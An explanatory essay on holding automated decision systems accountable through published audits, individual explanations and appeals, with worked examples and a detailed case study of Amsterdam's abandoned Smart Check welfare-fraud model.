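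Trade secrecy is also a stronger reason to withhold code or training data, which a competitor could copy, than to withhold error rates. *Gender Shades* measured error rates using only the software's outputs. If an auditor needs to see inside a system, the provider can allow it under a confidentiality agreement and publish the conclusions. A need for secrecy alone doesn't easily explain why the Spanish interior ministry refused a free, confidential audit of VioGén, its tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence.

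Selective disclosure is the most serious problem, though in theory it should correct itself. Suppose four providers have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and buyers assume that a silent provider is average, at 5%. The provider with 2% will publish. The average of the silent ones then rises to 6%, so the provider with 4% publishes too, and soon only the worst has a reason to stay silent. Grossman and Milgrom separately worked out this argument in 1981.

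The argument holds only if buyers know that each provider has a figure to disclose. New York's job seekers don't know whether an employer has one, so they have no reason to assume the worst when it publishes nothing, and an employer that withholds a bad result looks the same as one with nothing to report. A regulator could change this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no such tool. Anyone could then see that an employer that filed nothing had broken the rule.

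### What a deployer should publish

If the employer with 10,000 applicants publishes more than the law requires, the most useful figures are the rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful invitation for each group, at the cut-off the employer actually uses. It should add the number of people tested, the number whose group it doesn't know, the software version and the dates. If it presents its recruiters as a check on the system, it should publish their detection rate and false override rate. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a standard machine-readable format and a central collection in which old audits remain available.

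A trade union's statistician can use the full tables, while most applicants want to know whether software ranks them and whom to contact. The employer should send the tables directly to staff representatives, the regulator and applicants' groups, because these groups can act on them but may never look at the employer's careers page.

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual arrangement, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.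 A single employer can't set up this scheme, but it can let staff representatives choose the auditor and agree in advance to publish whatever the auditor finds.

That promise needs a penalty, because the employer will be most tempted to break it when the results are bad. The employer could commit to switching off the ranking if it has not published the annual audit by a fixed date, and give staff representatives the right to enforce this.

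## Notice, explanation and appeal for the people affected

Published audits help regulators and trade unions judge a system as a whole, but someone a lender or employer has just turned down needs information about their own case. To get a wrong decision corrected, that person has to learn that software was involved, understand why the decision went against them, contest it and win. The organisation then has to carry out the correction. People drop out at each step.

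### Learning that AI was used

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now apply regardless of a system's risk class, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* lists the duties as covering AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by features of their bodies. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* reports that providers whose content generators were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output.

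None of this helps a loan applicant whom software scores in the background. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement to December 2027 covers credit scoring and other essential services, as well as hiring.

Until then, applicants depend mainly on the GDPR, which requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions, so a lender that claims a person is meaningfully involved in its decisions may never mention the software. Even when the law requires notice, few people may receive it, as the scarcity of notices under New York's hiring law suggests.

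### What labels do to belief and behaviour

Most experiments on notices concern labels on AI-generated content. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, 1,500 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as drug imports. Some messages were labeled as written by an AI or by a human, and others had no label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that the messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

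This doesn't mean the labels failed. An argument for importing cheaper drugs is just as good if software wrote it, so a sensible reader might notice the label and still be persuaded.

Where a picture came from matters more when the picture is misleading. In two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, every label researchers put on misleading AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the post's claim. But a label that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photo or an AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average, and participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from.

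Labels can also mislead. The Debrief reports a study in which an AI label made accurate information seem less credible and often made misinformation seem more credible. People seem to treat the label as a clue to whether the content is true, when it only indicates that AI was used.

The participants in these experiments had no decision to contest. A notice to loan applicants, by contrast, is meant to get people with a good case to ask for reasons or a review. A lender could test directly whether its notice does this by randomly assigning applicants to receive one of two versions and counting how many in each group respond.

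### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. The agency argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

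Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency's actual profile of her differed from the one it sent her, it must explain how it arrived at the actual one.

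Organisations can no longer cite trade secrets to refuse access outright. An organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore barred the application of an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The customer still can't easily check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could compare them. Under the ruling, such data go to the authority or court first. This reasonably protects other people's privacy, but she then depends on the authority or court being willing to check the explanation.

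Few people would get as far as she did. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision, and the European ruling came more than five years later. The national court still had to decide the dispute after that, according to the European court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

Under the rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders that refuse credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them, whether or not a human took part in the decision. Lenders can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. However, the official interpretation lets them name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how it counted against the applicant.

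### One loan refusal, explained in two ways

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 70 points. Everyone starts with 50 points and gets one more for each €1,000 of yearly income and three for each year in their current job. The lender deducts one point for every 4% of the credit card limit in use and ten for each missed payment. One applicant's score looks like this:

| Factor | Applicant's record | Points |
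|---|---:|---:|
| Starting points | | 50 |
| Yearly income | €30,000 | +30 |
| Time in current job | 4 years | +12 |
| Credit card limit in use | 80% | −20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **62** |

A lender that refuses a woman a loan could list the factors behind the decision as "credit card balance, missed payment, time in current job". Or it could tell her what would have changed the result: she would have got the loan if she had used 48% of her card limit, or if she had not missed a payment.

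Now suppose the lender's file contains two mistakes. She has been in her job for five years, and the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name. Correcting her time in the job would only raise her score to 65, while removing the missed payment would raise it to 72 and get her the loan. Both mistakes look worth disputing from the list of factors, but with the second kind of explanation, she knows which document to send.

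But the lender chooses which change to mention. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of €38,000, and she would then have no reason to look at the missed payment. A fair explanation would therefore mention every item in her record that, if changed on its own, would have reversed the decision.

A true and complete explanation may still give her no ground for a challenge. If she did miss the payment, she learns how to qualify next time but finds no error to correct. She might explain that she was in hospital, but that helps only if someone at the lender has the discretion to take it into account. The rule itself may also be wrong, for instance if people who miss one payment hardly ever default, but finding that out takes the repayment records of thousands of borrowers, not just her file. Explanations are better at exposing wrong data about one person than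 at exposing a wrong rule, which is one reason organisations also need to test the system as a whole.

### Denials of medical care

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. They require the insurer's approval before certain treatments, known as prior authorisation. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of these denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. That is roughly 380,000 reversals and more than 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

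Not all of these denials involved AI, and the data don't show which did. A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Either way, the patient may have waited longer for treatment.

Appeal rates and outcomes vary widely between insurers. At Kaiser, 1.6% of denials led to an appeal, compared with 19.9% at CVS Health. Appeals succeeded in 51.0% of cases at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. An insurer that reverses nearly all appealed denials has good reason to examine how it makes its initial decisions.

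### How many wrong refusals an appeal repairs

If *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *w* is the share of those who win,

**share of wrong refusals repaired = *a* × *w***

If 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of those who appeal win, appeals correct 8% of the wrong refusals. In the hiring example, 25 of the 250 wrongly rejected applicants would appeal, 20 would get their interview and 230 would not. An appeals panel that made no mistakes would add only five interviews, while doubling the appeal rate would add 20, even with the panel's error rate unchanged.

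The Medicare Advantage figures can't go directly into this formula because they cover all denials, not just the wrong ones. Of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about nine after an appeal. Suppose insurers decided every appeal correctly. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, appeals corrected 11.5% of the wrong denials. If only a fifth of the unappealed denials were wrong, appeals corrected about a third.

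People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the second estimate more realistic. KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fit this. In 2022, 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport were appealed, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For medical equipment and supplies, the appeal rate was 1.5% and the success rate 63.9%. But Kaiser had the lowest rates of both appeals and success, so a low appeal rate doesn't always mean that only people with strong cases appealed. The 90% error rate alleged against UnitedHealth is uncertain for the same reason.

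### Complaints to social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave reported content up. They can complain to the platform and go to an independent dispute settlement body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

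Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives figures for these steps on one service. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, or 9.5%, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, or 35% of those complained about and 3.3% of all those removed. The percentages are approximate because a complaint can concern a removal from an earlier period. Nearly half of the removed items were spam, whose senders have little reason to complain.

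More recent figures show a higher reversal rate. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decision at least partly in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed the outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

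Platforms' own accuracy figures can look much better than these. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in the same half-year, 93.8% of them automatically, and put the accuracy of its automated removals at 97.6%. That implies about 2.5 million wrong automated removals, but TikTok reversed roughly 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The two figures may be consistent, because complaints can also concern accounts or content that TikTok left up, but a regulator should still ask TikTok to reconcile them.

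### Winning without getting the decision changed

Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in half a year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided themselves. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided. Maynard suggests that only strong cases get that far or that platforms judge their own decisions too generously.

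Another explanation is that platforms often don't take part. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, is free for users and made about 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. Where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. The default rulings raise users' success rate without showing that the platform's original decision was wrong.

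Platforms don't have to follow these rulings, and Appeals Centre Europe doesn't consistently learn whether they do. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. People who complained to it got the result they wanted in 69% of cases about TikTok, 53% about LinkedIn and under 7% about Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues work for User Rights and for a company that sells content moderation services, and both organisations have an interest in platforms taking these rulings more seriously. But the differences between platforms are too large to dismiss for that reason.

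The repair calculation therefore needs a third factor, the share *i* of successful appeals that the organisation carries out:

**share of wrong refusals repaired = *a* × *w* × *i***

If an organisation ignores half of the rulings against it, the 8% in the earlier example falls to 4%.

### People who never appeal

Some people have no reason to appeal, such as an applicant who has found another job. Others have a good case but don't know that they can appeal, can't understand the notice, or are too ill or busy to respond. Some never see the notice, like the Michigan claimants who no longer checked their online accounts. The amount at stake can also be too small for one person to contest, even when it adds up across thousands of people, as with a €10 phone contract.

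An appeals process can widen the gap between groups even if it treats everyone who uses it equally. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 university graduates and 1,000 non-graduates, and 20% of the graduates and 5% of the non-graduates appeal. If 80% of appeals in each group succeed, the lender corrects 160 wrong refusals of graduates but only 40 of non-graduates.

Unequal appeal rates also distort the measurement of errors. Meta publishes the share of automated actions on Facebook posts that it later reversed in each language, which ranges from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. The software may work better in Slovenian, or Slovenian speakers may appeal less often. Meta warns that it leaves some errors in place and reverses some actions that were not errors.

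The appeal process sometimes discourages people. The Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users can't add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The reviewer then sees much the same information as the first time, so the appeal loses its main advantage over ordinary review. Platforms may also suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. YouTube did this 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. Some limit on abuse is necessary, but users with a good case may worry that they will be suspended too.

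### Raising the share of errors that appeals repair

An organisation can review refusals without waiting for anyone to appeal. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. At the rates used earlier, appeals would correct 80 of these errors. If a second person reviewed all 10,000 refusals and caught only 40% of the errors, the lender would correct 400. But this costs far more than handling 100 or so appeals, and the second reviewer gets no new information from the applicant. A cheaper option is to make only the later stages automatic. For example, if a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial on appeal, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to file a second appeal.

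Advocates can raise both the number of appeals and their quality. A doctor who appeals for a patient knows which records the insurer needs. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and attributes the record month partly to strong engagement from user groups. Between those months it also began accepting cases about Instagram and suspended accounts, so the groups' engagement doesn't explain all of the increase.

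Suspending a decision during an appeal matters most when the decision takes something away from people. Someone who keeps receiving a benefit can wait for the result, and the organisation has a reason to decide quickly. Facebook, by contrast, shuts owners of terminated accounts out of the whole service while they appeal. But suspending decisions can attract hopeless appeals from people who only want to gain time, and keeping an account active would be dangerous if it was defrauding others. When a loan or job is refused, there is nothing to suspend, but a lender can keep its offer open and an employer can hold an interview slot.

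Successful appeals can help people who never appealed, if the organisation uses them to find other errors. Meta monitors how often users appeal its automated tools' decisions and how often they win. If a tool's figures look abnormal, Meta may have people check a sample of its recent decisions or withdraw the tool. In the loan example, the lender might learn from the 80 successful appeals that the software often attributes one person's missed payments to another with the same name. If this fault caused half of the wrong refusals, the lender could check the other files for it and correct about 460 of the remaining 920. That would raise the share of errors corrected from 8% to 54%. Australia missed a similar chance when it continued Robodebt after the tribunal's ruling.

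Appeals can reveal only the faults that people appeal against. If the lender learned from appeals alone, its system would improve most for the groups that complain most. The lender should therefore also re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals to estimate how many were wrong, which is the figure missing from the Medicare data.

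## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, where all three were applied

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to spare welfare applicants unwarranted investigations. Investigators may ask applicants for bank records, summon them to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations into applications find no wrongdoing, and the applicant may wait longer for money in the meantime. An appeal can't undo an unwarranted investigation. The city used transparency, inclusive design and human involvement to keep the model fair, and ended the project after a live pilot in 2023.

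Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account. It comes from a joint investigation in which the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants.

### The design

Amsterdam knew the risks of using algorithms to detect welfare fraud. The Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had also used an older scorecard that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

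Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to the investigators. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening and lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem. The city hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to protect vulnerable people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

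The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds up the results. In its simplest form,

**score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)**

Here *x*₁ might be an applicant's assets and *x*₂ the number of addresses on file. The model converted the sum to a score between 0 and 1 and flagged applicants above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A caseworker could see how much each characteristic contributed to the score. But the curve for addresses didn't show whether people with many addresses made more mistakes or whether investigators had been more suspicious of them in the past.

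The 15 characteristics excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model therefore could not use these facts directly, but other characteristics could still be correlated with them. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only from people whom staff had already singled out. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

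### Approval from reviewers, opposition from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that could introduce bias, including age.

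After two more meetings the council was still opposed. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's case was slightly stronger than this figure implies, because Smart Check looked for incorrect applications of any kind, and an honest mistake can also leave someone in debt. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because the council questioned whether the city should score every applicant to find a small minority. Measuring the algorithm's accuracy can't settle that question.

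The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

### Bias in the first version

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

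| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had decided to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. This choice made the problem look smaller than it did on the third measure, where, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who weren't Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. On the fourth measure, the bias was against Dutch applicants.

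The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace a human process, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The reweighting

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. An invented example shows the principle. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that 40 of the first group and 60 of the second were worth investigating. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 50. One common method therefore sets

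**weight = expected number of cases / actual number of cases**

Each of the 40 Western cases worth investigating counts as 50/40, or 1.25 cases, and each of the 60 non-Western ones as 50/60, or 0.83. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, each Western applicant counts as 0.83 and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate characteristics common among non-Western applicants with errors. This helps if the original difference came from biased investigators, but the model loses some accuracy if the difference was real.

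In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal results suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct other gaps. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

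### The pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports reports that the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists it as April to July.

| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
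|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It also flagged more people than before, and investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

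Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the population in ordinary work. In data where half of the cases are worth investigating, a score at the threshold of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% are, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.07/0.93, to roughly 0.1 to 1. An applicant just above the threshold would then have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, instead of 56%. This calculation gives only the scale of the error, because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged rather than the true share. A higher threshold would have fixed much of this part of the problem.

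The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, slightly more than its margin. A fair model could also have shown a worrying gap in a pilot of this size. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, but such a small pilot could hardly have ruled discrimination out.

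It is also unclear how directly the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot. But according to Lighthouse Reports' description of its method, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the conclusion that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' results with earlier applicants.

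De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot showing that the algorithm was heavily biased. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure and dates the final shelving to autumn 2024. The decision seems right even if chance explains some of the bias, because another year of testing would have exposed more applicants to a system that had not yet shown any benefit.

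### What outsiders could check

Amsterdam was unusually open about its model. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in early 2023, the city handed them over immediately. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals from before and after the reweighting for eight demographic splits.

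This arrangement let outsiders confirm the bias in the first version and discover that, in the pilot, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city had missed this, and later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The arrangement still required trust, because the journalists never saw the underlying records and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But they learned far more about Smart Check than the Spanish government has allowed anyone to learn about VioGén.

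The journalists published their findings in June 2025, long after the pilot had ended, so their scrutiny can't have stopped it. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, would also mislead people who rely on it. In it, the city marks Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model can identify applications worth investigating better than staff can and that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry includes no pilot results.

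### The caseworkers' part

According to the register entry, an employee of the enforcement department first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. If so, a second employee investigated it, and a third, from the income department, made the final decision. Staff in the income department could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city wrote instructions against automation bias and trained employees to use the model's output.

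This arrangement is strong in theory, since staff had access to the applicant's documents and investigators could obtain evidence that the model did not have. The first check mattered most because an employee who dismissed a wrong flag at that stage could spare the applicant an intrusive home visit. Some wrong flags in the pilot figures may therefore not have led to wrongful investigations.

The entry gives no figures for how many flags that first employee dismissed, or how many of those dismissals were right. The number of investigations went up, so the check did not filter out all the extra flags. The city could have collected these figures with little extra work, because the employee already reviewed every flagged case. Without them, nobody can tell whether the staff were correcting the model or mostly passing its flags on.

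The evidence against the model also came from the investigators, whose findings determined which flags counted as wrong. This makes the reversal of the bias harder to interpret. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had. The model may have come to flag applications in the same way as caseworkers, but investigators may also have judged some groups' applications more leniently.

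### Two readings of the same outcome

Officials can argue that the process worked. The city tested whether the model was fair and effective, found that it was neither, and stopped after a few months. By contrast, Australia kept Robodebt running for years after a tribunal member ruled its method unsound. Amsterdam spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which was small compared with the projected savings.

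De Zwart draws the opposite conclusion. He says the city used every recommended tool for responsible AI and still "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thinks the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She also asked whether the money could have paid for something else, such as more staff to contact residents in person.

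The Participation Council objected to Smart Check's purpose, but the pilot tested only its performance, so the pilot's failure doesn't prove the council right. The objection also had little power. If Smart Check had flagged fewer people and treated every group equally, the city would presumably have kept it without answering the council's objection. The city tested the model thoroughly but never put its purpose to a vote while it could still stop easily. The critics have the better argument on that point, and they can make it while accepting that the testing worked.

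Their argument is weaker on what should replace the model. Stopping Smart Check protected applicants from the model's errors but did nothing about bias among caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to a process its own analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that caseworkers discriminate and says the council had always maintained this.

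### What the city has done since

Several weeks before the pilot officially ended, Amsterdam responded to a critical report by the local audit office on the city's use of algorithms. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive promised to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms, discuss with the elected council how far bias can be excluded, and work out how to tell residents personally when an algorithm plays a part in a decision about them. The first two promises address IJmker's complaint but give welfare recipients no new power.

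Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city's later advice to its own staff, presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation. It praises the Participation Council's "valuable input" and notes that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but omits that the council had asked the city to discontinue it. A civil servant who followed the example would learn how to collect comments on a design, but not what to do when participants reject it.

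Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on the project, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council instead proposes distinguishing more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. This would reduce the harm of being investigated, whether a person or a model selects the cases.

The city still uses algorithms for people on low incomes. Since July 2025, a tool has picked out requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and a staff member makes the final decision, according to Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. This is closer to de Zwart's suggestion of an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to help but haven't applied, although the tax tool covers only people who have applied. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by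 mid-2025 it had postponed publication several times.
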